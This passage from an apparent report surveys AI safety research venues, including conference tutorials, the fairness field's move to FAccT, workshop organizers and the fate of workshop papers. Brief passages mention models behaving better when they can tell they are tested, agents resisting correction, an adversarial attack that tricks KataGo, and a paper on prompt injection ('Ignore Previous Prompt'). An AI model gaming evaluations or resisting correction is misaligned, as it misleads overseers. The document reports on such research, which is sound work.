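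1 − (1 − 0.112)²⁰ ≈ 0.91

So the company will very probably ship a setting that fails twice as often as it allows.

The tutorial began with a method called Learn-Then-Test. For each setting, the developer calculates a *p*-value, the highest probability of getting a result this good if the true failure rate were above the limit. A setting with no failures on *n* prompts has a *p*-value of 0.95ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure about a single setting, the company needs a *p*-value of at most 0.05, which takes 59 prompts without a failure. To be equally sure that none of 20 settings passes by luck, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by 20, which raises the number of prompts needed for each setting to 117, about double.

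The speakers then covered several extensions. One controls a quantile of the risk, roughly how bad things get in the worst tenth of cases, instead of the average. This helps address a weakness of cost limits in safe reinforcement learning, which is that they apply only to an average. Another handles several goals at once, such as keeping harmful answers rare without refusing too many harmless requests.

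The tutorial assumed no knowledge of multiple testing, and its speakers promised short programs that people could add to their existing work. The method's guarantee holds only if the developer can define and measure the risk and the test cases resemble those the system will receive in use. It is best suited to ordinary mistakes on ordinary inputs, because the second condition fails when an attacker writes new prompts to get past the chosen setting, or when a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better.

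*Science of Trustworthy Generative Foundation Models* had a much wider subject. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses. The speakers argued that trustworthiness should not be a "patch after the failure" and needs to become a science as rigorous as the one that produced the models. They planned to cover how to understand models' behaviour, how to measure and stress-test trust, and how to design trustworthy systems. The last part was on models that show humanlike cognitive behaviour, which the speakers thought would require new forms of alignment.

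The abstract argues for the subject more than it outlines what will be taught, and it names no method or result. It assumes that reliability, honesty and the other properties have enough in common to form one science, which is open to doubt because a model can improve on one and get worse on another. *From Tuning to Guarantees* would have given a doctoral student something to use the next day, but the broader tutorial was perhaps more likely to make someone consider changing their research subject.

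### The 2026 programme

NeurIPS has room for more speakers in 2026 because it is meeting in three cities. It has announced 13 invited talks, with six in Sydney, four in Paris and three in Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). The themes include explainability in Paris and AI's effects on communities and energy systems in Atlanta, along with science, mathematics, robotics and climate. The announcement mentions ethical, social and environmental impact, but not alignment or catastrophic risk. The listed themes don't cover everything the speakers will say, but the organizers would probably have mentioned alignment if it were the main subject of several talks.

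Safety researchers have more influence over tutorials, since they can propose them. The chairs accepted 19 of 62 proposals for 2026, or 31 per cent, compared with 22 per cent of workshop proposals. They judged scientific merit and the presenters' expertise first, then considered cities. With only 62 proposals, a few good ones on safety could change the tutorial programme. ICML had gone further that year by naming safety among its tutorial topics.

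NeurIPS has also planned a day of introductory teaching in Sydney for 7 December, before the main conference. In its call for proposals, NeurIPS (2026) asked for lessons on technical ideas behind many of the past year's papers, and listed "training and alignment techniques" as an example, alongside new architectures and evaluation methods. NeurIPS treats alignment here as a skill that newcomers to machine learning should have, and probably means methods for making chatbots follow instructions more than the problem of controlling systems smarter than their makers.

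## From workshop to separate conference

Some interpretability researchers have asked whether their workshop should become a conference. Fairness researchers, who also started with a one-day workshop at NIPS, faced the same question in the 2010s and decided to form a separate conference, now called FAccT. Their experience gives some idea of what safety researchers might gain and lose by doing the same.

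### How the fairness workshop became FAccT

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML) in Montreal on 12 December 2014, at the same NIPS where banquet guests discussed the publicity about superintelligence. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (Hardt and Barocas, 2014) described "growing anxieties" about the use of machine learning in employment, health care, education and policing. A White House report on big data had raised similar concerns earlier that year.

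The data scientist Cathy O'Neil attended. When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else interested in them. Her account of the day, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014), describes people from law, policy and computer science exchanging ideas.

FAT/ML met again at ICML in 2015 and at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2017, according to *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026). By then other researchers were running similar workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. In February 2018 the organizers brought these groups together for a two-day conference at New York University's law school, with Barocas as general chair. They called it FAT*, where the asterisk stood for the different endings of the workshops' names.

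A committee of 46 researchers chose 17 papers and six tutorials for the first edition. One of the two keynote speakers was a law professor. Foundations and companies, including Google and Facebook, provided the funding, according to FAccT. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT, after the 2020 edition.

| Edition | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Expected attendance |
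|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2018 | – | 17 | over 450 |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 725 | about 175 | – |
| Athens, 2025 | 812 | 218 | over 500 |
| Montréal, 2026 | 985 | 325 | – |

The later paper counts are from the programme chairs' reports, FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026). The attendance figures are rough because they are forecasts from press releases, the second of which is ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). Still, FAccT has grown mainly as a place to publish, since it accepted almost 13 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2018 but expected only slightly more people.

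### What independence brought

Unlike the NIPS workshop, FAT* had archival proceedings from the start. PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* includes Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The study became one of the best-known papers in the field. Doctoral students could now build a publication record on fairness without persuading reviewers at a general conference that their work was machine learning.

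Scholars in some disciplines need to publish in journals, so the conference lets authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings. In 2020, ACM FAT* did not tell reviewers which authors had chosen this option, so that it wouldn't affect their judgement. Few authors seem to need the option, since only 11 of the 218 papers accepted in 2025 appeared as an abstract alone.

Independence also let the organizers choose reviewers and chairs from outside computer science. Two computer scientists edited the first proceedings. By 2020 there were six editors, including the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. The 2025 programme chairs came from computer science, philosophy and law. Hardly any ICML reviewers could judge an argument about discrimination law, so for this kind of work a mixed committee was probably the biggest gain from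 independence.

For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 60 people connected with the conference. On a five-point scale, respondents gave an average of 3.95 for how far FAccT had exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how the mix of disciplines had affected the quality of reviews. The argument about splitting also started again within the new conference. Several respondents wanted separate tracks and reviewers for each kind of expertise, while another objected that this would create silos.

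In 2026 the programme chairs tried a round of revisions, a practice that is more common in journals and that workshop organizers at NeurIPS would hardly have time for. After the first round of reviews they accepted 109 papers and invited revisions of another 304, due within three and a half weeks. They eventually accepted 216 of the revised papers, which made up two-thirds of the programme.

### What independence cost

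One of the eight goals in FAccT's 2019 strategic plan was to "avoid being an island", which meant that the conference and the rest of computer science should engage with each other's work. In 2022, Laufer and colleagues still heard concerns that FAccT might isolate people who care about values from "the main body of the technical community".

The separate conference appears to have replaced the FAT/ML workshop to some extent. FAT/ML met once more at ICML, in July 2018, five months after the first conference, and Dudy and colleagues list no later edition. Machine learning researchers could no longer drop in from other ICML sessions, although other fairness workshops have since appeared at the general conferences.

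FAccT also draws far fewer people, with expected attendance in Athens at about 2 per cent of NeurIPS attendance that year. If one in a hundred NeurIPS participants had visited a fairness workshop, that would have been 264 people, more than half of FAccT's expected total.

Some technical researchers came to feel less welcome. Respondents to the 2022 survey rated the development of algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit, but lower than three other topics as a priority for the conference. One respondent described people speaking "with true disdain towards engineers". In 2026, 32 of the 325 accepted papers had system development and deployment as their main area, compared with 115 on evaluation. Evaluation papers can be highly technical, though, so these counts don't show that machine learning researchers have left.

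None of this measures how many machine learning researchers read fairness papers before and after the split. Laufer and colleagues found that machine learning still dominated the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, even as work in law, social science and ethics increased. The most cited paper in their "Fairness and ML" group, by Hardt and two co-authors, had appeared at NIPS in 2016. Researchers with a strong technical result could evidently reach a larger audience by publishing it in the main track.

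As an independent conference, FAccT also has to find its own sponsors, and some are companies whose products its authors criticize. In a 2025 poll of 128 people in the FAccT community, Dudy and colleagues found no consensus on how much corporate funding or presence is appropriate. But 72 per cent rejected ending financial support for attendees as a way to reduce the need for sponsors. The respondents were volunteers, equal in number to about 6.5 per cent of the conference's main online channel, so they may not be typical.

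Reviewers are also scarce. Submissions rose by 21 per cent in 2026, but the number of reviewers fell from almost 700 to 640, and each had an average of 4.4 papers. Some also had to spend time on papers they suspected of containing undisclosed AI-written text. The interpretability workshop in Seoul had both problems too.

### AIES and SafeAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large general AI conference, hosted a series of workshops on AI, ethics and society from 2015. The third, in San Francisco on 4 February 2017, still covered alignment and ethics together, according to its programme, AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017). Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell contributed a talk on the off switch, and other speakers discussed how to teach ethics to AI practitioners and how to model ethical theories.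 The day ended with a panel on value alignment, ten months before *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* at NIPS.

A year later, AAAI and the ACM held a conference on the same subject, AIES. It began as a small gathering alongside the main AAAI conference and later became independent. According to AIES (2025), submissions stayed between 162 and 278 a year until 2023, then rose to 468 in 2024 and 748 in 2025. Independence probably explains little of that growth, because interest in AI's effects on society was rising nearly everywhere after the release of ChatGPT.

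AIES has had more success than FAccT in finding reviewers. Its programme committee grew from 44 people in 2018, or one for every 3.7 submissions, to 690 in 2025, or almost one per submission. A separate conference can therefore enlarge its reviewer pool, at least when its subject is suddenly popular.

According to AAAI, the programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy, and AAAI's own press publishes the papers. The 2025 edition, in Madrid, accepted 238 papers. One of its two general chairs, Kush Varshney, had helped organize the first interpretability workshop at ICML. The programme still included a session on alignment, called "Alignment with Whom?", a question closer to Frauke Kreuter's than to Russell's. The ninth edition is scheduled for 12–14 October 2026 in Malmö, according to AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024).

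SafeAI, another workshop series at AAAI, began in 2019 and did not become a separate conference. Its organizers, who included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, brought AI researchers together with engineers who assess the safety of systems such as cars and aircraft. They published the papers through CEUR, a free online series for workshop proceedings. A workshop can therefore offer formal publication while staying at its host conference, if the host allows it, but authors may then be unable to submit those papers to a main track.

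### Venues for safety itself

Long-term safety never fitted easily into FAccT. The 2019 plan limited the conference to problems that were "realistic over the near-term" and excluded purely hypothetical ones. Four months later, the *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR put fairness and reward hacking in the same category. A researcher studying agents that might one day resist correction could submit to the workshop but would have had trouble at FAccT.

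Several venues have since opened for such work, or for parts of it:

- SaTML, which hosted the chatbot contest of 2024, belongs to the engineering society IEEE. It first met in 2023 and publishes archival papers, mostly on attacks, defences, privacy and related subjects. The 2026 edition was in Munich.
- The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later. It covers policy as well as research.
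- The Technical AI Safety Conference, first held in Tokyo in April 2024 with the company Noeon Research as host, is built around talks and posters.
- AAAI opened a special track on alignment at its main conference in 2025 and repeated it in Singapore in January 2026. The papers appear in the conference's ordinary proceedings.

SaTML and the AAAI alignment track differ greatly in reach. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 130 papers from SaTML's first three editions, about 43 per edition, and 14,137 from six years of AAAI, almost 2,400 a year. An alignment paper in the AAAI track therefore appears beside thousands of papers on other subjects, while a SaTML paper has far less competition for attention but is read mostly by people who already care about security or trust.

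IASEAI's founders wanted to undo an earlier separation between safety and ethics researchers by bringing them into the same association. Roytburg and Miller welcome this but point out that the association's call for papers still tends to put the two subjects in different tracks.

### Do separate conferences keep people apart?

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the distance between the two groups. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms typical of safety or ethics, and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the terms in their papers, and mapped who had written with whom.

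Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people with the same label. This is higher than the figure for safety researchers (73.5 per cent) or ethics researchers (68.2 per cent) alone, so it must depend on how the calculation treats mixed authors. Mixed authors made up 51 per cent of the network, which hardly suggests two closed groups.

A second test is more convincing. A safety researcher can reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers through five or fewer co-author links. The figure would be 21.5 per cent if the labels were random, so the gap is real but moderate.

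Roytburg and Miller think separate conferences help sustain the divide, along with separate funding and university departments. Their own data are a reason to doubt that conferences matter very much. FAccT, AIES and SaTML published 1,603 papers during the period, so at least three-quarters of the 6,442 papers must have come from general conferences on AI, machine learning or language technology. Safety and ethics researchers apparently kept to their own collaborators there too.

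The study covers contact between safety and ethics, not between safety and the rest of machine learning, and people can learn from each other without writing a paper together. But it suggests that sharing a venue is not enough to make two groups work together.

### Staying, splitting or becoming a track

As with the interpretability workshop, organizers who split off from a general conference gain space and control but lose casual visitors. They gain more by leaving if the conference lacks reviewers who can judge their work. Fairness researchers needed lawyers and social scientists, whom ICML did not have. AI governance researchers have much the same problem, but interpretability researchers do not, because many of the best reviewers for their papers already go to ICML and NeurIPS.

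A track is a compromise between a workshop and a separate conference. In 2025, NeurIPS had three tracks, each with its own chairs, reviewers and criteria, but held all their poster sessions together at the main conference. An alignment track on this model would have expert reviewers and archival papers, and people who came for other topics would still come across its posters.

Only the conference can create a track, and its chairs would decide what counts as alignment. Organizers would also give up the discussions and invited talks that make a workshop worth attending. Some reviewers of a safety paper in the main track may never have worked on safety, but they have to read it closely enough to judge it. If a safety track had its own reviewers, authors might get fairer reviews, but the paper would lose what may be its most attentive readers from outside the field.

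Safety researchers could also run a separate conference and a workshop at the same time, as fairness researchers briefly did in 2018. They could publish work that needs lawyers or security experts at the conference and keep a non-archival workshop at ICML or NeurIPS for everyone else. Both would need organizers, who would probably ask the same few people to review.

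## Who organizes the workshops

Organizers, like reviewers, are in short supply. Ten people filled almost half of the places on the organizing teams of eight safety workshops held between 2016 and 2026. The table groups all the organizers by where they worked or studied at the time. None of them worked for a government, so the table has no column for it.

| Workshop | University | Company laboratory | Nonprofit or independent group |
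|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, ICML 2016 | Jacob Steinhardt, Percy Liang (Stanford); Tom Dietterich (Oregon State); Adrian Weller (Cambridge) | – | Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) |
| *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, NIPS 2016 | Steinhardt, Liang (Stanford); Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley); Weller (Cambridge); David Duvenaud (Toronto) | – | – |
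| *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, NIPS 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan (Berkeley); Steinhardt (Stanford); Duvenaud (Toronto); David Krueger (Montréal) | – | – |
| *Safe Machine Learning*, ICLR 2019 | Weller, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (Cambridge); Andrew Trask (Oxford); Christina Heinze-Deml (ETH Zürich) | Silvia Chiappa, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato, Ray Jiang (DeepMind) | – |
| *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, ICML 2021 | Dan Hendrycks (Berkeley); Sharon Li (Wisconsin–Madison); Dietterich (Oregon State) | Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Jasper Snoek (Google); Chiappa (DeepMind); Sebastian Nowozin (Microsoft) | – |
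| ML Safety Workshop, NeurIPS 2022 | Steinhardt, Dawn Song (Berkeley) | Nicholas Carlini (Google); Krakovna (DeepMind) | Hendrycks (CAIS) |
| Mechanistic interpretability, ICML 2024 | Fazl Barez (Oxford); Mor Geva (Tel Aviv); Lawrence Chan, Kayo Yin (Berkeley); Max Tegmark (MIT) | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Atticus Geiger (Pr(Ai)²R Group) |
| Mechanistic interpretability, ICML 2026 | Andrew Lee (Harvard); Andy Arditi (Northeastern); Anna Soligo (Imperial College London); J Rosser (Oxford) | Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Iván Arcuschin (Poseidon Research) |

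Some workshops, such as ICLR's *SafeML2019*, publish their organizers' affiliations. The conference listings for NIPS 2017, ICML 2021 and NeurIPS 2022 give only names, so the affiliations in those rows come from other records from around the same time. For example, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists Krueger at Montréal, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists Steinhardt at Berkeley and Carlini at Google.

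Published lists of organizers can be incomplete. The official ICML page for the 2026 interpretability workshop names only Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, which would suggest that the team included nobody from a large company. The workshop's own site, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, listed six organizers when the call for papers opened, including Nanda.

Of the 49 places in the table, people at universities held 32 (65 per cent), company staff 12 (24 per cent), and people at nonprofits or small independent groups five (10 per cent). The sample is small and not random. NeurIPS 2026 alone has more workshops with safety-related titles. The table includes none of the workshops on language models' social harms, though the 2024 interpretability workshop was largely about language models. In a team of five, one person's affiliation also shifts the team's shares by 20 percentage points.

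The company share of organizers was zero before 2018, half between 2019 and 2022, and two of 13 places after that. These figures are weak evidence of a rise and fall, because the last two workshops were both on interpretability. Google and DeepMind, which Google owns, supplied at least 11 of the 12 company organizers. Each of the five teams from 2019 onwards included someone from Google or DeepMind. None of the eight teams had anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the "company laboratory" column provides very little information about companies other than Google.

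### The same people in different jobs

The 49 places went to only 36 people. Steinhardt held four of them, Weller three, and eight others two each.

Steinhardt also helped organize the ICML 2017 edition of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, whose other organizers included Hadfield-Menell and Weller (ICML, 2017). This brought his total to four safety workshops in 18 months. He later moved to Berkeley, and Hendrycks writes in *ML Safety* that Steinhardt and Song advised his doctorate there.

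The five organizers of the 2022 ML Safety Workshop came from a university, two laboratories and a nonprofit, as varied a mix of employers as any in the table, but most of them had worked together before. Hendrycks had recently finished his doctorate under two of the others, Steinhardt and Song. Carlini had written the research agenda behind the workshop with Hendrycks and Steinhardt. Only Krakovna had neither of these ties to the others.

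Weller, who stayed at Cambridge, helped organize both the reliability and human interpretability workshops at ICML 2017, connecting two groups of researchers who had few other visible ties. By 2019 he also had a post at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which is the closest anyone in the table comes to government.

The two interpretability workshops had seven organizers in 2024 and six in 2026, and only Nanda was on both teams. None of these organizers appears elsewhere in the table, whereas each of the six earlier teams shared at least one member with another. A new group had evidently taken over by 2024, at least in interpretability.

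Several people would count differently in another year:

- Critch was at a safety nonprofit in 2016 and at Berkeley by 2020.
- Hendrycks went the other way, from Berkeley to directing CAIS.
- Dragan was a Berkeley professor in 2017 and a senior figure at Google DeepMind by 2025. If the 2017 team had met again that year, the change in her job alone would have given it a company member.

Some organizers also fit in two columns. Krakovna and Tegmark both co-founded the Future of Life Institute, but the table lists Krakovna as company staff and Tegmark as an academic. Moving them to the nonprofit column would raise its total from five places to eight. Someone's employer is therefore a poor guide to whether they belong to the safety community, especially if that employer is a company or university with staff both inside and outside the community.

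### What each kind of organizer brings

Zamzmi and colleagues encourage teams "bridging academia and industry". This gives safety researchers a practical reason to recruit colleagues from elsewhere, even if they aren't trying to reach a wider audience.

Established professors give a workshop credibility. In 2016, few machine learning researchers knew the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the institute's two organizers would probably have found it harder to get a workshop accepted without Dietterich and Liang. Organizers from universities also include doctoral students, who have more to gain than most from meeting senior people. Two of the seven organizers of the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop were doctoral students.

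Organizers who work at companies can often recruit colleagues as speakers and sometimes secure funding. Google and DeepMind sponsored travel awards for the 2019 workshop on uncertainty and robustness, according to ICML. Two of the workshop's five organizers worked for them at the time. Funding helps because ICML and NeurIPS don't pay speakers' travel costs.

A nonprofit can make organizing part of somebody's job. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists the 2022 workshop among the organization's past projects. The center's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) reports that the workshop cost about $10,000 excluding prizes, apparently mostly for staff time. That is a small sum for an organization with paid staff, but a doctoral student who does the same work has to take the time from research.

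Governments have helped with other safety events, such as Gray Swan's 2025 contest, which the UK's AI Security Institute co-hosted. Officials could contribute knowledge of what regulators need to test, but organizing a workshop helps a civil servant's career less than an academic's.

### Conflicts of interest

Academic organizers may want to give space to their own group's work. At least four of the 50 papers in ICLR's published programme for the 2021 security workshop had an organizer among their authors. Tom Goldstein was an author of three, and Bo Li and Song co-wrote the fourth with Hendrycks. Many entries name only one author, so the number could be higher. This was ordinary practice at the time and doesn't mean the papers were weak. All four would be ineligible under the NeurIPS rules for 2026.

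The NeurIPS ban extends to organizers' doctoral students and postdocs, so it harms a small field more than a large one. A professor who leads one of the few big groups working on a subject may have to choose between organizing the workshop and letting the group submit to it, so some of the best-qualified people will probably decline to organize.

Organizers who work at companies may be reluctant to feature work that embarrasses their employer, or too ready to accept colleagues' work. NeurIPS at least bars organizers from decisions on submissions from their own organization. *Safe Machine Learning* in 2019 would have needed such a rule, because reviewers could see authors' names and half of the organizers worked at DeepMind. Only the other four could have judged a DeepMind paper without a conflict.

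Nonprofits usually have a research agenda to promote. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) estimated the value of its 2022 workshop, it expected attendees' research to shift very slightly "in the direction of those avenues most relevant to CAIS". Professors also hope to interest people in their own subjects, but CAIS could use $100,000 to encourage the research it preferred and then measure the result by how relevant it considered the research.

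The chairs who choose the workshops can also have conflicts of interest. ICLR, like NeurIPS, keeps chairs out of decisions on workshops from their own company. One of ICLR's four chairs for 2026, Andre Araujo, worked at Google DeepMind, so three could still judge a proposal from a Google team. ICML had only two chairs and lists one of them, Courtney Paquette, at both McGill University and Google DeepMind, so the same rule would have left one person to decide. Paquette and the other chair, Neu, don't say how they handled such cases, and there is no sign that they favoured anyone. But Google staff help organize so many workshops that these conflicts must come up often, and a third chair would make them easier to handle.

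### How the 2026 limits change the teams

The largest team in the table had eight organizers, so the limit of eight would not have affected any of these teams. Some related workshops had larger teams. According to ICML, ten people organized the 2019 workshop on the security and privacy of machine learning, including Steinhardt, Liang and Song. Weller was on another team of ten at the same conference.

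It is unclear whether smaller teams will be less mixed. A team that has to drop two people might lose the outsiders who connected it to another field, or it might lose two well-known people who would have done little of the work. ICML also allows any number of unlisted volunteers, so a list of eight organizers may leave out some of the people doing the work.

The limit of two proposals per person probably matters more, because it applies to proposals submitted and not just to those accepted. Suppose every proposal has a 22 per cent chance of acceptance, as at NeurIPS 2026, and the decisions are independent. Someone on five proposals would have about a 71 per cent chance of organizing at least one workshop:

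1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71

With two proposals, the chance is about 39 per cent. A well-known researcher therefore has to choose which teams to join, and most new teams will not have one. That opens places to newcomers, but it could also make it harder for safety researchers to find a partner from another field if few senior people there are interested in safety. NeurIPS reports only five exceptions to the limits in their first year.

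When an earlier group wanted to return to ICML, Neu and Paquette decided case by case whether to readmit it or give a new group a chance at the same topic. The interpretability organizers included one experienced member and five people who had not been on the 2024 team.

### Applying the test of mixed organizers

The ICML 2016 workshop meets the test most clearly, because its organizers included two people from a safety organization as well as established machine learning researchers such as Dietterich. The NeurIPS 2022 workshop also meets it, because Song and Carlini were known for their work on security, but this is less impressive because the organizers had ties to one another.

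The other teams are harder to classify. The NIPS 2016 and NIPS 2017 teams fail the test if it is taken literally, because everyone on them was at a university. Yet Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell were already working on safety, and CSER co-sponsored the 2016 workshop. The ICLR 2019 team had nobody from a safety nonprofit either, but Krakovna worked on long-term safety at DeepMind, while Chiappa's work included fairness. The ICML 2021 team leaned heavily towards mainstream uncertainty research, and Hendrycks was its clearest link to the safety community.

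The test works least well for interpretability. The 2024 team was fairly mixed, with Geva from language processing and Tegmark from physics. Most of the 2026 organizers are younger researchers who began their careers after mechanistic interpretability had become both a safety topic and an academic one, so asking which side they come from may no longer make much sense.

At least six of the eight teams were mixed, judging by people's research as well as their employers, and none was made up entirely of staff from safety organizations. This is moderately good evidence that the organizers wanted to reach beyond the safety community, but weak evidence that they did. For example, the 2019 ICLR workshop named a varied group of 44 reviewers, with 28 at universities only and 13 at companies only, including three at OpenAI. The organizers could choose these reviewers but not what people submitted,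 and few of the accepted papers were on long-term safety.

Organizers had even less control over who came. Krakovna gives a head count but no breakdown of the audience. NeurIPS could ask returning organizers for both. A list of attendees' employers would not be enough, because knowing that someone works at Google doesn't tell you whether they already work on safety. Organizers would also have to ask people what they work on and whether they had been to a safety event before.

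## What becomes of workshop papers

Workshop organizers seldom know much about who attended, but anyone can look up what happened to the papers. The share of a safety workshop's papers that later reach a main track or a journal is one sign that the workshop is a bridge. Nobody seems to have published that share for safety workshops, or for machine learning workshops in general. The closest evidence is a study of papers that NeurIPS rejected.

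### Where rejected papers go

NeurIPS received 1,678 papers in 2014 and rejected 1,264 of them. For *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence searched the database Semantic Scholar for each rejected paper. They looked for a similar title and checked that the original contact author was among the authors.

| What the search found | Papers | Share of rejected papers |
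|---|---|---|
| A version published in another venue | 427 | 34% |
| Only a preprint on arXiv | 177 | 14% |
| Only a PDF elsewhere online | 76 | 6% |
| Nothing | 584 | 46% |

A third is a minimum, because the search would miss a paper published under a completely new title. If all 584 missing papers had been published, the share would be 80 per cent. The true figure is probably much closer to a third, since published papers are easier to find than abandoned ones.

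How many rejected papers survive also depends on which venues are counted. ICML took 33 of them, later editions of NeurIPS took 15 and ICLR took 13, for a total of 61, or about 5 per cent of the rejected papers. A researcher who counted only these three conferences, the largest, would conclude that rejected papers nearly always disappear, but a good many survive if every venue is counted. AAAI took the most, 72, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that timing helped, because its deadline came six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions.

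These papers are a poor stand-in for workshop papers. Their authors all thought the work was ready for a main track, which is not true of everyone who submits to a workshop. But reviewers had just rejected all of them, while some workshop papers go on to be accepted.

### Why authors go to workshops

In *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, Jagielski describes publishing habits in privacy and security, which he expects to hold for machine learning more broadly. Most often, authors take preliminary work to a workshop and later submit a full version to a conference. This can take a long time. The full version of one of Jagielski's own 2020 workshop papers was still not online when he wrote.

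Some authors publish a paper only at a workshop. They may think the workshop is a good enough venue, or decide that the paper isn't worth more effort because conferences keep rejecting it or another group has published the same idea. After the release of ChatGPT, Jagielski and his co-authors chose not to take one paper beyond a workshop, because it would have needed more experiments to be interesting enough for a conference.

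Other authors have already submitted the full paper to a conference, or had it accepted, and bring a shorter version to a workshop to reach a particular community. Jagielski adds that a workshop paper can be an excuse to travel to the conference.

A single publication rate mixes all these cases. Suppose a workshop accepts 100 papers, 40 of which are already under review at a conference that accepts one in four. Ten of those 40 will get in regardless of the workshop. If ten of the other 60 are published later, the workshop can report a publication rate of 20 per cent, even though it had no effect on half of those publications.

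Workshops' rates are also hard to compare because their rules differ. For 2025, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues asked NeurIPS organizers to explain how they would discourage authors from presenting finished work. The 2026 interpretability workshop in Seoul welcomed papers from the ICML main conference, all of which would count as successes before the workshop opened.

### Twenty safety papers

Three small groups of safety papers show what a proper count would have to handle: the five long-term papers at ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop in 2019, the ten best papers at the ML Safety Workshop in 2022, and the five papers honoured by the ICML interpretability workshop in 2024.

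Three of the five papers from 2019 were experimental studies of agents, by Krueger and colleagues, Carey, and Kenton and colleagues. The other two were Vanessa Kosoy's design for an agent that avoids traps with an adviser's help and Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for private regulators of AI.

Kosoy's result is a theorem about regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best possible policy. According to Krakovna, a trap is a state in which regret grows in proportion to time. An agent that falls into one and loses 1 point per step has lost about 10,000 points after 10,000 steps, and its average loss stays at 1 point per step. Kosoy's agent has sublinear regret, so its average loss falls over time. If its regret grew with the square root of time, for example, it would have lost about 100 points after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. Main-track reviewers could accept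 a theorem like this without having any view on long-term safety.

Clark and Hadfield's proposal had no obvious place in a machine learning conference in 2019, five years before ICML opened its position paper track, and would have suited a law or policy journal better. Anyone who searched only machine learning conference proceedings would record it as a failure, whatever its effect on policy.

One of the 2022 winners has the clearest later history. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go-playing systems. The first version, posted on 1 November 2022, reports that the attacker won over 99 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and over half when KataGo searched deeply enough to be nearly superhuman. The attacker was bad at Go, and human amateurs beat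 it easily. It won by tricking KataGo into ending the game early, when the score favoured the attacker, according to the version for the ML Safety Workshop. The paper won a best-paper award and an award for its x-risk analysis, according to *GoAttack Poster* (2022) by ccstan99, who designed the team's poster.

ICML published the work in July 2023, between seven and eight months after the workshop, under a stronger title, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attack was stronger too, winning over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by causing it to make serious blunders. It also worked, unchanged, on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo to resist the attack didn't remove the weakness.

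AE Studio's *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, an essay by a company whose employees also won, says that the workshop accepted over 100 papers and gave ten of them best-paper awards. Two more of the ten are certain:

- *All's Well That Ends Well*, the University of Oxford paper on side effects.
- *Ignore Previous Prompt*, on attacks that use simple text inputs to misdirect a language model, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro of AE Studio.

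A fourth winner was probably *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, by Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell. It presents an automatic search for natural-looking features that fool an image classifier. These features are meant to make the classifier's weaknesses easier to understand than ordinary adversarial examples do.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop honoured five of its 93 accepted papers in 2024:

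| Paper | Main idea |
|---|---|
| *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* | categories, and the relations between broad and narrow ones, have a regular geometry inside a model |
| *InversionView* | researchers can read what an activation encodes by finding the inputs that produce similar ones |
| *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* | statistical tests can check whether a small part of a network really does the job that researchers attribute to it |
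| *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* | experiments that change one part of a network can overlook real causes, for example when another part would have had the same effect |
| *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* | board games provide a test of sparse autoencoders, because researchers know what the model should track |

The workshop took papers under review elsewhere but not papers that a conference or journal had already accepted. If a main track accepted any of these five, it did so after the paper was submitted to the workshop, but possibly before anyone there had discussed it. The main conferences were accepting interpretability papers by then, and it would be surprising if they had accepted none of the five.

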